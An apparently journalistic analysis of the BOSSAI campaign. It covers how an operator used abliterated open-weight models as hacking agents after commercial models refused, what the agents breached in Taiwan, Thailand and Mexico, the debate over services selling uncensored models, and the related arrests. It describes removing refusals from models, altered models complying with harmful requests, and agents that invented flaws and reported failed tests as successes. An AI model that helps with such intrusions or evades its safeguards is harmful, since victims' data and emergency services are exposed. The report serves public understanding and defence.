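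Size is another likely cause of BOSSAI's trouble. A model that runs on a few graphics processors at home has to be fairly small, and small models tend to be worse at long tasks whether or not anyone has altered them. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports a wide range of scores for the open-weight models in Booz Allen's test of 18 models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 38 and GLM-5.2 scored 37, but Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder came last with 4. Without the names of the BOSSAI models, it is impossible to tell how much of their weakness came from the alteration, their size or slow hardware. The difference matters for the future because an attacker with money can use larger models and faster hardware.

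Weak models were still good enough for some of the targets, because finding an open interface or an old database flaw doesn't take the best model. The published accounts don't match each theft to a model, but if abliterated models carried out nearly all the attacks, they very probably extracted the Taipei dispatch records and the data from the Thai universities.

### How altered models respond to harmful requests

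An abliterated model may still refuse occasionally. The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, whose pilot results Tech Against Terrorism published in July 2026, gives an idea of how often. The organisation listed 152 ways someone could misuse AI for terrorism and tested 26 of them on 23 open-weight and four closed models. It wrote three versions of each request, with a harmful purpose, a benign purpose and no stated purpose. The testers used only text and did not follow up on answers or try again after a refusal. They graded nearly 2,500 responses, roughly 90 per model.

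Two of the 27 models were altered builds, which the testers included as a worst case alongside the standard versions. One complied with 89% of the requests and the other with all of them. Across the whole sample, 57% of responses were full refusals, and in another 15% the model warned that the request was dangerous but answered anyway.

The pilot is limited evidence about BOSSAI. It covered terrorism rather than hacking, and it tested only two builds. The benchmark also measures whether a model is willing to help, not how skilled it is, and a willing model may still help badly. Tracebit's altered builds, for example, raised few objections to attacking but mostly failed at it. The BOSSAI operator couldn't get commercial models to agree to help, and the local models lacked the skill.

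The pilot's results also do not support a simple ranking of models by country. MiniMax, a Chinese model, came close behind the two safest models, Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3 from Abu Dhabi. This fits with the refusals that Acronis saw from Chinese models.

### Whether the refusals did any good

The argument for the refusals is that a safeguard can be worth having even if it only slows an attacker. The operator wanted capable commercial models to find and exploit weaknesses but couldn't get them to, and ended up with tools that invented flaws and overlooked real ones. Bad results took up time that the operator could have spent attacking another bank or fire department.

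The refusals may have reduced the number of victims, but they did not prevent all the harm. Someone copied dispatch records from seven districts of Taipei, and other models' refusals did not help the people in those records. Any reduction is a guess, because the files record only what happened, not what the operator would have done with willing commercial models.

A weaker model may also not limit an attacker for long, because a good harness can make up much of the difference. In Booz Allen's test, a harness closed a 67-point gap between Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Mythos. But Sonnet 5 is a large company's general-purpose model, and a small altered model may improve much less.

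A more awkward objection for the AI companies is that their models built the servers, scripts and working tool connections that the altered models needed to attack. This may have been the part that the operator would have found hardest to do alone.

A model probably couldn't refuse this kind of help without also refusing it to ordinary developers. The company that provides the model, however, can look across an account's requests and notice that a customer who keeps asking for help with break-ins is also building a fleet of servers. Neither Acronis's summary nor the press coverage indicates whether any company did this, or whether the operator lost an account.

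Acronis says it is unclear how the models would have reacted to a forged engagement letter. A model in a conversation can't easily check that a letter is genuine or that the person who signed it owns the system. The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark gives some reason for concern, since its pilot found that models' answers to the same technical request depended heavily on its stated purpose. The BOSSAI files show only that the refusals held when the operator offered no proof.

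The refusals probably reduced the damage, since the operator kept trying commercial models and the replacements performed worse. That benefit depended on the operator not forging a letter and on the altered models available to the operator being poor, neither of which the AI companies control.

### A growing supply of models that do not refuse

Altered models were easy to find well before BOSSAI. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, found that people had downloaded some of them more than a million times, and that one had over 19 million installs. It also found such models inside hundreds of malicious applications, including ones that generate harmful code. WYSU reported that removing guardrails had become far more accessible and popular in the months before May 2026. The law firm Akerman cites the creator of one tool for altering models, who counts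 more than 3,500 variants made with it and 13 million downloads. The two sets of figures cover different models, and the download totals don't measure criminal use because they include downloads by researchers, hobbyists and automated systems.

Users still need suitable hardware to run most of these models. Abliteration, a startup founded in Palo Alto in 2025 and named after the technique, runs altered models itself and sells access, so its customers don't need that hardware. In August 2026 it launched an altered version of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Customers can use it through a web browser or an API, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*.

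The choice of model matters because GLM-5.3 is much closer to the best commercial models than anything likely to run on a home computer. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities and planned to let only selected security partners use it, in controlled environments. That restriction became much less effective once outsiders could alter the model and sell access. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, presented its results alongside those of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations.

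| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding security flaws and confirming they are real | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: turning flaws into working attacks | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 was about equal at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them. These figures are all for the unaltered model. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reported Abliteration's claim that the original's reasoning, coding and agentic strength "carry over unchanged" in its version. Tracebit's results suggest otherwise, but they are for a much smaller model that someone else altered.

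In October, Abliteration added a cheaper product based on a DeepSeek model. *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’* (Wright, 2026) noted that researchers disclosed two serious flaws that same week in PHP, the programming language behind about seven in ten websites.

There is no sign that the BOSSAI operator used this service. Acronis says the operator ran models locally, and the Investigation Bureau dates the first attacks to April, four months before the altered GLM-5.3 went on sale.

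### The defenders' argument and the reply

Abliteration argues that security staff need models that will behave like an attacker. Devon, a co-founder, told TechCrunch that the aim is to let defenders "move as fast as possible" by modelling bad actors, according to SC Media. A company spokesperson told Gizmodo that Abliteration's models still won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm, and that customers can add a moderation layer with their own rules.

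The complaint behind this defence is real. In July 2026 an autonomous agent attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, with what the company called "tens of thousands of automated actions". Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face's security team first tried to investigate with a leading American model, then had to switch to GLM-5.2. Soni and Singh, also writing for Reuters, explain that the leading American models declined the task because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. That uncertainty slowed Hugging Face's investigation. It also led commercial models to ask the BOSSAI operator for proof, which slowed the attacks in Taiwan.

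However, Hugging Face used Z.ai's original release of GLM-5.2 to analyse data from an attack that had already happened. Its experience is a good argument for models that refuse less often, or for giving known security teams wider access, but a much weaker one for selling strangers a model with almost all its refusals removed. SC Media reports that some security companies find the altered models valuable for advanced test attacks, while others prefer to adapt existing models.

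Critics reply that attackers can buy the same access. AI safety specialist Andrew Yoon compares abliterated models to "sociopaths" and expects people to use them for harm. Wright notes that when TechCrunch tested Abliteration's AI, the AI agreed to write code for stealing saved browser passwords and to help with growing a dangerous pathogen. Anthropic altered GLM-5.3 in its own tests, found that almost all the model's refusals disappeared, and concluded that states and other groups would probably use models like it to cause real harm. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers distrust open-weight models, but its result is consistent with those for the two altered builds in the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark.

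The dispute is largely about who the customers are. Abliteration had not introduced robust identity checks when SC Media described the service, so it could not reliably limit its product to the defenders it says it serves. Anthropic vets Mythos customers, which shows that a company can supply a model with fewer cyber safeguards and still check who its customers are, though a team in the middle of an attack may not have time to be vetted. US law required neither identity checks nor vetting. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "alarming" that American companies were selling dangerous capabilities without any regulation. Gizmodo reported that the federal scheme for checking new models before release was voluntary and exempted open-source models.

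Regulating sellers would affect services like Abliteration's more than people like the BOSSAI operator, who ran models on private hardware. But the sellers offer a large model and the computers to run it, both of which that operator lacked.

### If open-weight models keep improving

Refusals gave protection in the BOSSAI case because the models that refused were more capable than the ones that didn't. That gap is narrowing. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models in cyber ability by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. CAISI still judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

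If the lag stays at four to seven months, the best open-weight models of mid-2027 will be about as good at hacking as the best closed ones were around the start of that year. An operator who repeated the BOSSAI campaign with an altered version of one of these models could expect fewer invented flaws, fewer missed targets and less checking by hand. A commercial model's refusal would then do little to hinder an attacker, who could use an open-weight model that was nearly as good.

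This could slow down if altering a model damages its abilities, as Tracebit's small test suggests it may. Developers might also find ways to train refusals so deeply that removing them ruins the model, but none has convincingly shown that it can do this. The largest models also need far more computing power than a few home graphics processors can supply, although using a hosted service removes that obstacle.

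A developer can withdraw or restrict a closed model if criminals abuse it, but can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Before releasing an open-weight model, the developer therefore needs to test how well its refusals survive alteration. After release, the targets have to provide more of the protection. A database panel with a default password or a patient platform without a login is open to any model that looks for it, and the owner can fix either weakness without knowing which model attackers will use.

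## Taipei's dispatch records and other emergency-service targets

Acronis's findings cover seven targets linked to Taiwan's emergency services, counting the fire-department systems in five cities as one. The agents copied records from a 119 dispatch system in Taipei and got into a database at a company that supplies dispatch technology. They also found a Taipei fire department platform where anyone could view patients' records, though accounts differ on whether they copied those records. Acronis did not confirm a break-in at any of the other four targets.

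### What the dispatch records reveal

The dispatch records cover seven of Taipei's twelve districts. The agents copied them from the dispatch system's API, an interface that would normally supply data to a command-centre map or an app on a crew's tablet. An API returns records in a regular format that a program can save, so copying a thousand takes little more effort than copying one. It is unclear how many call records the agents copied or what period they cover.

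The records include the time, type, status and street of each call. Neither The Hacker News nor Lagonsin lists names, phone numbers or medical notes among the fields.

A stranger might learn from a single record that an ambulance went to a certain street at three in the morning and that the case is now closed. If the street is a short lane with a few houses, the neighbours could probably work out who the patient was, but on a long road lined with apartment blocks it could be any of thousands of people. The record also reveals more to someone who already knows part of the story, such as an employer whose employee lives on that street and called in sick the same day.

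A large set of records reveals patterns, such as repeated ambulance calls to one short street, which suggest a care home or a seriously ill resident. A scammer could also look for streets with a recent fire and call people there, posing as an insurer or a city official. The scammer would have to get the phone numbers elsewhere, but knowing the date and time of the fire would make the call convincing.

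These case records show where someone has asked for help, which is more useful to anyone who wants to get to the scene than live ambulance tracking would be. Old records are mainly a threat to privacy, but an outsider who can request new ones every few minutes can reach the address while the emergency is still happening. It is unclear whether the agents copied the Taipei records once or requested them repeatedly.

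An earlier case in the southern city of Kaohsiung suggests how people use fresh records, though it has no known link to BOSSAI. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that prosecutors accused a man surnamed Pan of hacking the fire department's mobile dispatch and emergency medical systems over more than four years and selling the information to funeral businesses. According to Focus Taiwan, prosecutors allege that the businesses combined it with Google Maps and a website that streamed live surveillance footage, then sent staff to the scene. Some staff reportedly arrived before the ambulance and handed out business cards. Investigators estimated that each firm gained five to ten extra funerals a month. Focus Taiwan reported that Pan admitted the offences.

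The lack of exact addresses in the Taipei records protects people less than it might seem to, because maps and street cameras can make up for a missing house number. The Investigation Bureau accuses the BOSSAI suspects of a similar trade, but 詹 reported that this allegation concerns data from the National Fire Agency and Taoyuan, not the Taipei records.

### The patient platform: exposed or stolen?

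Lagonsin reports that the Taipei fire department's open patient platform held patients' vital signs as well as the ECG readings and ambulance video from 2018. An ECG can reveal a heart condition, and a video can show a patient's face, injuries and relatives.

Acronis claims in its summary that the attacker stole medical data, but in its detailed account of the platform it describes the data only as exposed. Lagonsin's article has the same inconsistency, listing emergency patient care records among the confirmed thefts near the top and describing them as exposed further down. Lagonsin was working from Acronis's research, so the article probably repeats Acronis's inconsistency and is not a second source for the theft.

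The summary may be using "medical data" loosely, to include the dispatch records. These came from an emergency service and show where people needed an ambulance, and the agents certainly copied them. If so, the summary is defensible but misleading, because most readers will take "medical data" to mean patients' charts.

The agents may also have saved a few patient records while checking that the platform was open. Viewing a record online sends a copy to the viewer's computer, so there is no sharp technical line between viewing and copying. Still, saving a few records as proof would be very different from downloading the whole collection.

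A large theft of ambulance video seems unlikely. Acronis had access to the victims' data on the attacker's server, and it would very likely have included a collection of stolen video in its detailed account, because the footage would have been among the most shocking material there.

The difference matters a great deal to the patients because, if the platform was only exposed, the fire department can end most of the danger by closing it. Some doubt would remain, since others may have visited the platform before the agents did. The department's access logs could show who downloaded what, if it kept them long enough. Many organisations keep such logs for months rather than years, and nobody has said publicly how long the platform was open. The patient data dates from 2018, but the platform could have become reachable much later.

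If someone did take the records, closing the platform does not remove the copies. The consequences can last a long time, as they did after an attack on Mackay Memorial Hospital in Taipei in February 2025. The following month, the hospital was investigating claims that 16.6 million documents containing patient data had leaked, and it urged people to watch out for online scams, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. In June 2026, about sixteen months after the attack, Taipei prosecutors charged two men with buying patients' records from a foreign hacking group and looking for chances to resell them, according to 三立新聞網's *馬偕、彰基醫院遭駭客入侵 2台男泰達幣買個資被起訴* (2026). The records apparently came from Mackay and from Changhua Christian Hospital, which attackers had hit with the same software.

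The Taipei platform might be less useful to ordinary scammers than a hospital database. The published descriptions don't list names, phone numbers or identity numbers, and patients are harder to contact without them. But a patient can't change an ECG or a face on a video like a password. Someone who recognised a patient could use the footage to blackmail or humiliate them, even if it was old.

Neither Taipei's fire department nor the city government appears to have commented publicly on the patient platform or the dispatch records. Mackay issued its warning before the authorities had confirmed that the leaked documents were Mackay's, so Taipei could also advise patients before settling every question. The city is also better placed than Acronis to say whether anyone took the records, because complete logs from the platform would cover everyone who used it, while the attacker's server can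 show only what one visitor kept.

### The five other targets

The Hacker News lists five further targets connected to the emergency services. The agents got into only one of them.

| Target | Weakness or method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of fire-dispatch technology | Default login on a database control panel | Access to at least 18 tables; a web shell attempt failed |
| Emergency management information system | Encryption key left in the website's code | Administrator's identity exposed; no confirmed break-in |
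| National disaster-response centre | Scanner reported a critical flaw in Apache, a widely used web server program | The flaw did not exist |
| National Fire Agency's sign-on portal | Repeated guessing of logins | No confirmed access |
| Fire-department systems in five cities | Scans to identify their software | No confirmed break-in |

The login at the supplier was for the "root" account, which usually has full control of a database, so the agents could probably have changed or deleted data as well as read it. There is no report that they changed or deleted any. The contents of the tables are unclear. A supplier's database might hold only demonstration data, or details of its customers' systems, in which case one forgotten password could put several fire departments at risk.

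The agents then tried to plant a web shell at the supplier through a publicly catalogued software flaw with a CVE number. The attempt failed, perhaps because the supplier had installed the fix or because the agents made a mistake. If the supplier had installed the fix, it had done so without changing the factory password on its database.

When someone logged in to the emergency management system, the site gave their browser a session cookie, a small piece of data that the browser returned with each later request so that the site recognised the user. The site encrypted its cookies with AES-256, a strong and very common method, but the developers had put the key in JavaScript code that every visitor's browser downloaded. Anyone who read the code could therefore also read the contents of a cookie, which included an administrator's identity.

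The exposed key may have been the most serious of the five flaws. Depending on how the site checks its cookies, someone with the key might be able to pose as the administrator. Acronis did not confirm a break-in at the site, and the agents apparently got nothing more from the key. AI helped more with this find than with the others, because a language model can quickly search thousands of lines of website code for a stray key, which is tedious for a person. Ordinary scanners can also search for keys.

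The disaster-response centre did not have the reported Apache flaw, which would have let an outsider run commands on its server. The report may have come from the testing tool that produced many other false alarms. Staff could have ruled out the flaw only by checking which version of Apache they were running.

A single sign-on portal lets employees use several systems with one login, so a correctly guessed login at the National Fire Agency could have opened more than one system. Each wrong guess normally leaves an entry in the portal's log, so the agency should be able to tell when the attempts took place and whether any succeeded. Acronis's finding covers only this portal and the period visible in the operator's files, so it neither supports nor rules out the Bureau's allegation that the suspects got into the agency's systems.

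The scans in five cities did the least harm. They identified the software on servers, which can be done without breaking in. But when researchers publish a flaw in one of those programs, the attacker will already know which fire departments use it.

### Basic measures that would have stopped the breaches

A required login would have kept the agents out of the patient platform. Making the platform reachable only from the fire department's own network would have been even simpler, and would protect the records even if someone later misconfigured the login. The department could also have moved the 2018 data elsewhere. It may have had good reasons to keep old patient records, but few to keep ambulance video on a website outsiders could reach.

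Changing the default password on the dispatch-technology supplier's database control panel would have kept the attackers out. The change takes minutes, though keeping track of every panel is usually harder. Blocking outside connections would also have worked, and these panels rarely need to be open to the whole internet. Fire departments can't make these changes on a supplier's computers, but they can require them in the contract and pay a tester to check.

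How to fix the dispatch API depends on how the agents got in, which neither The Hacker News nor Lagonsin explains. If anyone could query the API without logging in, it needed to require a login. If the agents used a stolen or guessed login, the problem was that the login gave access to too many records. An ambulance crew using a tablet needs the details of its own calls, and perhaps those of nearby crews, but is unlikely to need the records of seven districts. A limit on the number of records per user would have reduced the theft, and an alert for unusually large requests might have stopped it sooner.

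A dispatch system is harder to secure than a patient archive because crews need information within seconds, often on mobile devices, and a failed login could delay an ambulance. Departments can reduce this risk by registering each device in advance, so that the system recognises it without a password. The system also has to exchange data with other agencies, and each connection needs its own limits.

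In Kaohsiung, the National Fire Agency and the city's fire department tried to limit access and display less data, but the intrusions continued, according to Focus Taiwan. Investigators also said that abnormal connections between June and August 2024 disrupted the 119 system. Acronis reported no such disruption in Taipei, but the Kaohsiung case shows that intruders who only want data can still disrupt an emergency service.

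It also suggests that monitoring was weak. The alleged hacking went on for about four years, and the Investigation Bureau's Kaohsiung office began investigating only after a tip-off in August 2024, another Taipei Times (2025) article reported. Someone regularly checking the connection logs might have noticed the intruder years earlier.

Taoyuan's fire department has announced more of its plans than Taipei's has. Besides changing the security of its links with other systems, it is watching for abnormal logins and log entries, blocking malicious network addresses and installing endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors individual computers for suspicious behaviour, 張 reported. 詹 added that the department will regularly change its encryption settings to protect its communications.

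Blocking addresses is of limited use against an attacker who can rent a new server within minutes, and EDR might not react to an outsider reading an open patient platform, because the web server is working as its owner configured it. The regular penetration tests that Taoyuan also promised look more useful against the weaknesses in Taipei, since a competent tester would very likely find a platform without a login or a database with its factory password. But the tests have to include suppliers and forgotten systems, because a test limited to a department's main dispatch system would have missed both weaknesses.

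## Universities, financial firms and government systems in three countries

Outside the emergency services, the confirmed thefts were at three Thai universities and a lending firm in Taiwan. The operator also compiled more than 300,000 records of personal data in Mexico, probably without breaking into anything.

### Two counts that news reports mix up

The agents entered or collected data from systems at only about ten organisations. As far as Acronis could see, most of the hundreds of organisations targeted were at most scanned or placed in a queue. Lagonsin overstates what happened when it opens with cyber attacks against "hundreds of organisations in 11 countries", as does SpringNews when it refers to damage in at least 11 countries.

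| Stage | Organisations | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted in any way | Hundreds | 11 |
| Attacked, including those reached | About 25 | Not stated |
| Reached | About 10 | 3 |

The individual cases add up to a similar total for the last row. Four were in Taiwan (the Taipei dispatch system, the open patient platform, the supplier of dispatch technology and the lender), three were universities in Thailand, and one was a directory website in Mexico. That makes eight, or ten with the two other Thai universities where the agents confirmed a flaw but are not known to have taken anything. Acronis may have counted differently, for instance by treating the two Taipei systems as one organisation.

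Mexico counts as one of the three countries only because the agents collected data there. Lagonsin and Reyes describe no break-ins in Mexico, so a count limited to break-ins would include only two countries.

### What the agents took from Thai universities

The operator had picked out 489 systems at 45 Thai institutions, and the agents used SQL injection to take data from three universities. Lagonsin reports that they extracted a 2,563-row table of administrators from one university and student information from the other two.

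Few universities have 2,563 people running their computers, so the table may cover anyone with some editing rights on a website, such as lecturers and departmental secretaries. It could also include people who left years ago. The harm it could do depends largely on whether it contains passwords and how the university stored them. Most sites keep only a scrambled version, which an attacker has to crack by guessing, but some older ones keep the password itself. SpringNews warns that criminals can use leaked administrator passwords to get into other systems, but this is a general warning and does not establish that the table held any passwords.

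"Student information" is just as vague. It could mean a list of names and student numbers or full files with home addresses. SpringNews mentions impersonation and call-centre scams as possible uses, and a caller who knows a student's faculty and year would sound more convincing.

SpringNews wrote on 12 November that theft from the two universities with a confirmed flaw had not yet been established. Lagonsin had still not reported any theft six days later. The universities' web server logs might show whether anything was stolen, because extracting a table by SQL injection usually takes many odd-looking requests.

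ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response centre, has issued six recommendations for this kind of attack. The most useful one here is to check websites and APIs regularly for flaws, which the universities could have done with the same free testing tools the operator used. ThaiCERT also recommends multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. This probably wouldn't have prevented the thefts, because SQL injection often works through a public web page and needs no login, but it would make stolen administrator passwords much less useful. ThaiCERT's advice to restrict access to data could have limited the losses if the universities had applied it to websites as well as staff, for example by preventing a site that only displays course information from reading a table of administrators.

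### A Taiwanese lender and a faulty card check

Lagonsin reports that the agents confirmed 16 injection points at the lending firm, places where text sent to the website could reach its Microsoft SQL Server database as a command. Such a high number suggests that the developers had made the same mistake throughout the site, although testing tools sometimes count a single flaw several times when several pages share it. Developers have known for decades how to prevent this by writing database queries so that a visitor's text can never run as a command. Fixing an old site this way means finding every query, because a single missed one is enough to let an attacker back in.

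The agents then extracted data from an account table, which may have held borrowers' loan records or only website logins. Loan records would be valuable to fraudsters because they identify people who have needed money and may need it again. The number of people affected is unclear.

In its summary, Acronis mentions confirmed breaches only at universities and emergency services, not at the lender. This looks like an oversight, since The Hacker News and Lagonsin both report the extraction in their accounts of Acronis's findings.

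Lagonsin also describes a flaw in a mobile payment service that let users link a bank card to the app even if they entered the wrong CVV, the short security code printed on the card. The code is supposed to show that the user has the card, so ignoring it makes a stolen card number easier to use.

There is no report of a theft through this flaw, and the finding should be treated with some caution. BOSSAI's agents often mistook failed tests for successes, and they could easily have misread this one, because an app might appear to accept a card that the bank then refuses at the first payment. The test also required a card number, and Lagonsin does not say whose number the operator used.

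### Mexico's phone records: compiled, not stolen

Lagonsin and Reyes both write that the operator built the list of roughly 206,800 Mexican home phone records, which also contains names, addresses and postal codes. Reyes gives its sources as official statistics, postal lists and telecoms data, but these don't easily explain the names. Statistical offices normally publish figures for whole neighbourhoods, postal lists match codes to places, and telecoms regulators often publish which blocks of numbers belong to which area. The operator could use such data to work out where wealthy people live and how their phone numbers are likely to begin, but not who lives at each address.

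The names may well have come from phone directories, which Acronis lists among the operator's targets. In that case, the official data would mainly have shown which entries to look up. The names could also have come from an older leak, although the published accounts contain no evidence of one. The accuracy of the list is also unknown, and the agents used to make it were prone to inventing things.

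The operator separately scraped about 124,000 more records from a directory site, according to Lagonsin. Scraping means using a program to copy web pages in bulk. Scraping public pages doesn't require a break-in, though it may violate the site's terms or privacy law. The two collections together contain about 331,000 records, but some households could appear in both.

"Breach" is therefore the wrong word for the Mexican case unless evidence of an intrusion turns up. The lists could still do harm. The larger one covers affluent neighbourhoods in several cities and would give a scammer or burglar thousands of households to target, whereas a phone book mostly helps people who already know whom they want to call. Compiling such lists is hard to prevent because no single flaw makes it possible. A directory site can limit how many entries each visitor looks up, but official statistics and postal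 codes have to stay public.

### Banks, government portals and the rest of the target list

Most kinds of target on Acronis's list have no reported break-in at all.

| Type of target | Furthest result reported |
|---|---|
| Universities | Data taken from three in Thailand; confirmed flaws at two more |
| Lenders | Account data taken from one firm in Taiwan |
| Mobile payments | Faulty card check at one service; no known theft |
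| Phone directories | About 124,000 records scraped from one site in Mexico |
| Government portals in Taiwan | No known break-in |
| Military systems | One found in Honduras, which an agent dropped |
| Banks | No known break-in |
| Online shops | No known break-in |
| Gambling sites | No known break-in |

In the published accounts of Acronis's findings, Taipei's emergency systems are the only government systems the agents reached. 張 reported that the authorities also accuse the suspects of breaking into the systems of the National Fire Agency and Taoyuan's fire department. Lagonsin names government portals as one focus of the campaign in Taiwan but gives no results for them. Acronis lists "banks and lenders" together as targets, so readers could easily mistake the theft from the lender for a theft from a bank. The phrase "military systems" also sounds more alarming than the one case the accounts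 describe.

It is hard to tell how far the agents got with the banks, shops and gambling sites. Some could be among the roughly 15 organisations they attacked without a confirmed break-in, and the agents may have only scanned others.

### Why the success rates are misleading

The agents took data from three of the 45 Thai institutions, or about 7 per cent. Including two others with confirmed flaws raises the figure to 11 per cent. Counting systems instead of institutions lowers it to 0.6 per cent, but that figure is not very informative, because an intruder needs only one weak system at each university.

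The 45 institutions are a poor basis for a success rate because the agents can't have attacked them all. They attacked only about 25 organisations in all countries, including around five that they reached outside Thailand. They could therefore have attacked at most 20 or so Thai universities, which would mean they took data from at least 15 per cent of those. This estimate assumes that Acronis counted a test for SQL injection as an attack, not just a scan.

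Across all countries, the agents reached about 10 of the roughly 25 organisations they attacked, or about 40 per cent. Two of these were hardly break-ins, because the Taipei patient platform had no login and the Mexican directory site was presumably open to everyone. Without them, the rate is 8 out of 23, or about 35 per cent. The true rate could also be higher than 40 per cent, because some of the 15 unconfirmed attacks may have worked. With so few organisations, each one changes the rate by about four percentage points.

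Ten is a far smaller share of all targets. If there were 500 organisations, for example, it would be 2 per cent. But an organisation still in the queue when the researchers looked hadn't resisted an attack, so counting it as a failure for the agents may overstate its security.

The 40 per cent figure probably overstates the chance of a break-in at a well-run bank, because the operator had favoured targets that looked weak, at least in Thailand. A reliable success rate would require a fixed list of targets, completed attacks on all of them and a check of every result. The campaign had not reached that point.

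### What the targets suggest about the motive

Acronis could not identify a goal "beyond compromising as many organizations as possible" and presumed that the operator wanted to make money. Lagonsin adds that the company found no clear political or ideological motive.

The choice of targets fits the presumption fairly well. Banks, lenders, online shops and gambling sites all hold money or data that can be used to get it. The Mexican list is perhaps the best evidence, because the main reasons to single out affluent neighbourhoods are to sell things to the residents, cheat them or rob them. An intelligence service would have little use for a general list of well-off households, though it might want the phone numbers of a few officials.

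A spy might choose universities, emergency services and military systems as targets. But the operator seems to have favoured the Thai universities that looked easiest to break into, and the agents took administrator and student data from them, not research. That doesn't rule out espionage, since SQL injection yields only what is in the database behind a website, and the operator may have hoped for more valuable data.

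The Investigation Bureau alleges that the suspects sold ambulance information to funeral businesses, 張 reported. That would be a much more specific aim than any Acronis identified, but it would explain only part of the campaign, since funeral businesses in Taiwan would have no use for Thai students' records or Mexican phone numbers.

The operator may have been doing separate jobs for different customers, in which case the targets would look random only when viewed together. Or the operator may have been trying out a new system on whatever looked weak, planning to work out later what would sell. The second explanation is closer to Acronis's description and requires fewer people, but it doesn't account well for the effort that went into the Mexican list. Messages to buyers or payment records would help decide between the two, but Acronis mentions neither in its summary.

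## The arrests in Taiwan and the alleged sale of ambulance data

### From a funeral dispute to a hacking case

Su, the funeral operator caught in Zhongli on 2 September, had no legally registered company. 詹 reported that officers who came to stop his row with the bereaved family searched him and found a vape cartridge of etomidate, an anaesthetic in Taiwan's most serious class of illegal drugs. They arrested him on the spot, so the case that led to BOSSAI began with a drug arrest, alongside the suspected fraud against families.

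A Taoyuan prosecutor directed a larger team to investigate how Su had heard about the death, made up of Zhongli police, the Investigation Bureau's cybersecurity unit and its Taoyuan office, according to 報新聞. The task force concluded that Su got information from the three alleged hackers, surnamed Chang, Lin and Li, and from the fire-service radios, which he allegedly bought from a dealer surnamed Yang. The two sources would have complemented each other, since a radio carries crews' live conversations and a dispatch record gives a location that someone can look up on a map.

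The accounts differ on Su's role. The police say he worked with the three men to obtain the information. 詹 reports that Su had been plotting with them since April and that the group then sold the information to the funeral trade. In 張's account of the Bureau's findings, the hackers sold the information, and Su isn't named. He could therefore have been a customer, a partner or a middleman.

The number of buyers is also unclear. Chinese nouns usually don't show whether they are singular or plural, so the Bureau's term for the buyers could mean one funeral business or several. Su is the only funeral operator the authorities have identified. The published accounts don't include the price or the number of calls or funerals won.

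### Searches, charges and detention

Besides arresting the three alleged hackers and Yang, the police called in two witnesses. The police date their searches to 10 and 12 November, while the Bureau dates its own to 12 and 13 November. The dates probably differ because the search on the 10th concerned Yang and the radios, which the Bureau left out of its announcement, and because the work of the 12th ran into the next day. Neither the police nor the Bureau has confirmed this.

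The police sent the case to prosecutors on suspicion of offences under the Telecommunications Act, the Personal Data Protection Act and the Criminal Code's provisions on computer misuse. They have not said who is suspected of which offence, but the telecoms allegation presumably covers the radio eavesdropping.

Accounts of what happened next conflict.

| Person | Alleged role | Outcome according to the police | Outcome according to 詹 |
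|---|---|---|---|
| Chang, 36 | Hacker | Detained | Detained |
| Lin, 35 | Hacker | Detained | Detained |
| Li, 38 | Hacker | Bail of NT$137,000 | Bail of NT$137,000 |
| Yang, 54 | Radio dealer | Court refused to detain him | Not stated |
| Su | Funeral operator | Not stated | Detained |

Wu Ching-yi, a spokesperson for the Taoyuan prosecutors, told 詹 that the court had granted their request to detain three people. But 三立新聞網 names only Chang and Lin as detained, and 台灣大紀元's *駭客竊資售殯葬業者 兩駭客遭羈押* (2026) also reports that two hackers were detained.

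The accounts may conflict less than they appear to. The police list covers only the four men arrested in November, so it would omit Su even if he was in custody. Alternatively, the figure of three may be the number of detention requests, since prosecutors asked the court to detain Chang, Lin and Yang, and the court rejected the request for Yang. All the accounts that name the detained men include Chang and Lin.

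The court also barred the detained men from contact with outsiders, which judges in Taiwan do when they see a risk that suspects will agree on a story or destroy evidence. The order is not a finding of guilt. Taiwanese law limits detention during an investigation to two months, with one extension of up to two more, so prosecutors have until about mid-March 2027 to indict Chang and Lin while they are in custody. They do not appear to have announced an indictment by early December 2026. Li's bail of a little over US$4,000 could mean that prosecutors think he played a smaller part, or only that they think he is unlikely to flee.

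### Why early news of a death is worth money

According to the Control Yuan's *調查報告* (2026), the funeral firm that reaches the scene of a death first and speaks to the family customarily gets the job. The Control Yuan, the branch of Taiwan's government that investigates misconduct by officials, was looking into emergency workers who had leaked news of deaths to funeral firms. The firms were paying to reach families before their competitors did. A family that has just lost someone often has no undertaker in mind, has to arrange for the body to be moved, and is in no state to compare prices.

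A call about an out-of-hospital cardiac arrest (OHCA) gives a firm an especially long head start, because it comes before a doctor has declared a death. Falls and fevers also produce dispatch records, but these are of little use to a salesman because very few of those patients die.

In December 2025, prosecutors indicted ten firefighters in New Taipei, the city that surrounds Taipei, and four people from three funeral companies in a bribery case, according to Focus Taiwan's *New Taipei firefighters indicted over bribes, leaks to funeral firms* (2025). The companies allegedly paid NT$3,000 to NT$15,000 (roughly US$100 to US$500) for each tip that won them a funeral, and one paid less if the family was poor. Focus Taiwan puts the total at nearly NT$1.28 million, and the Control Yuan puts it at NT$1.541 million. Some of the firefighters allegedly handed over their own usernames and passwords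 so that a funeral director could log in to the ambulance system.

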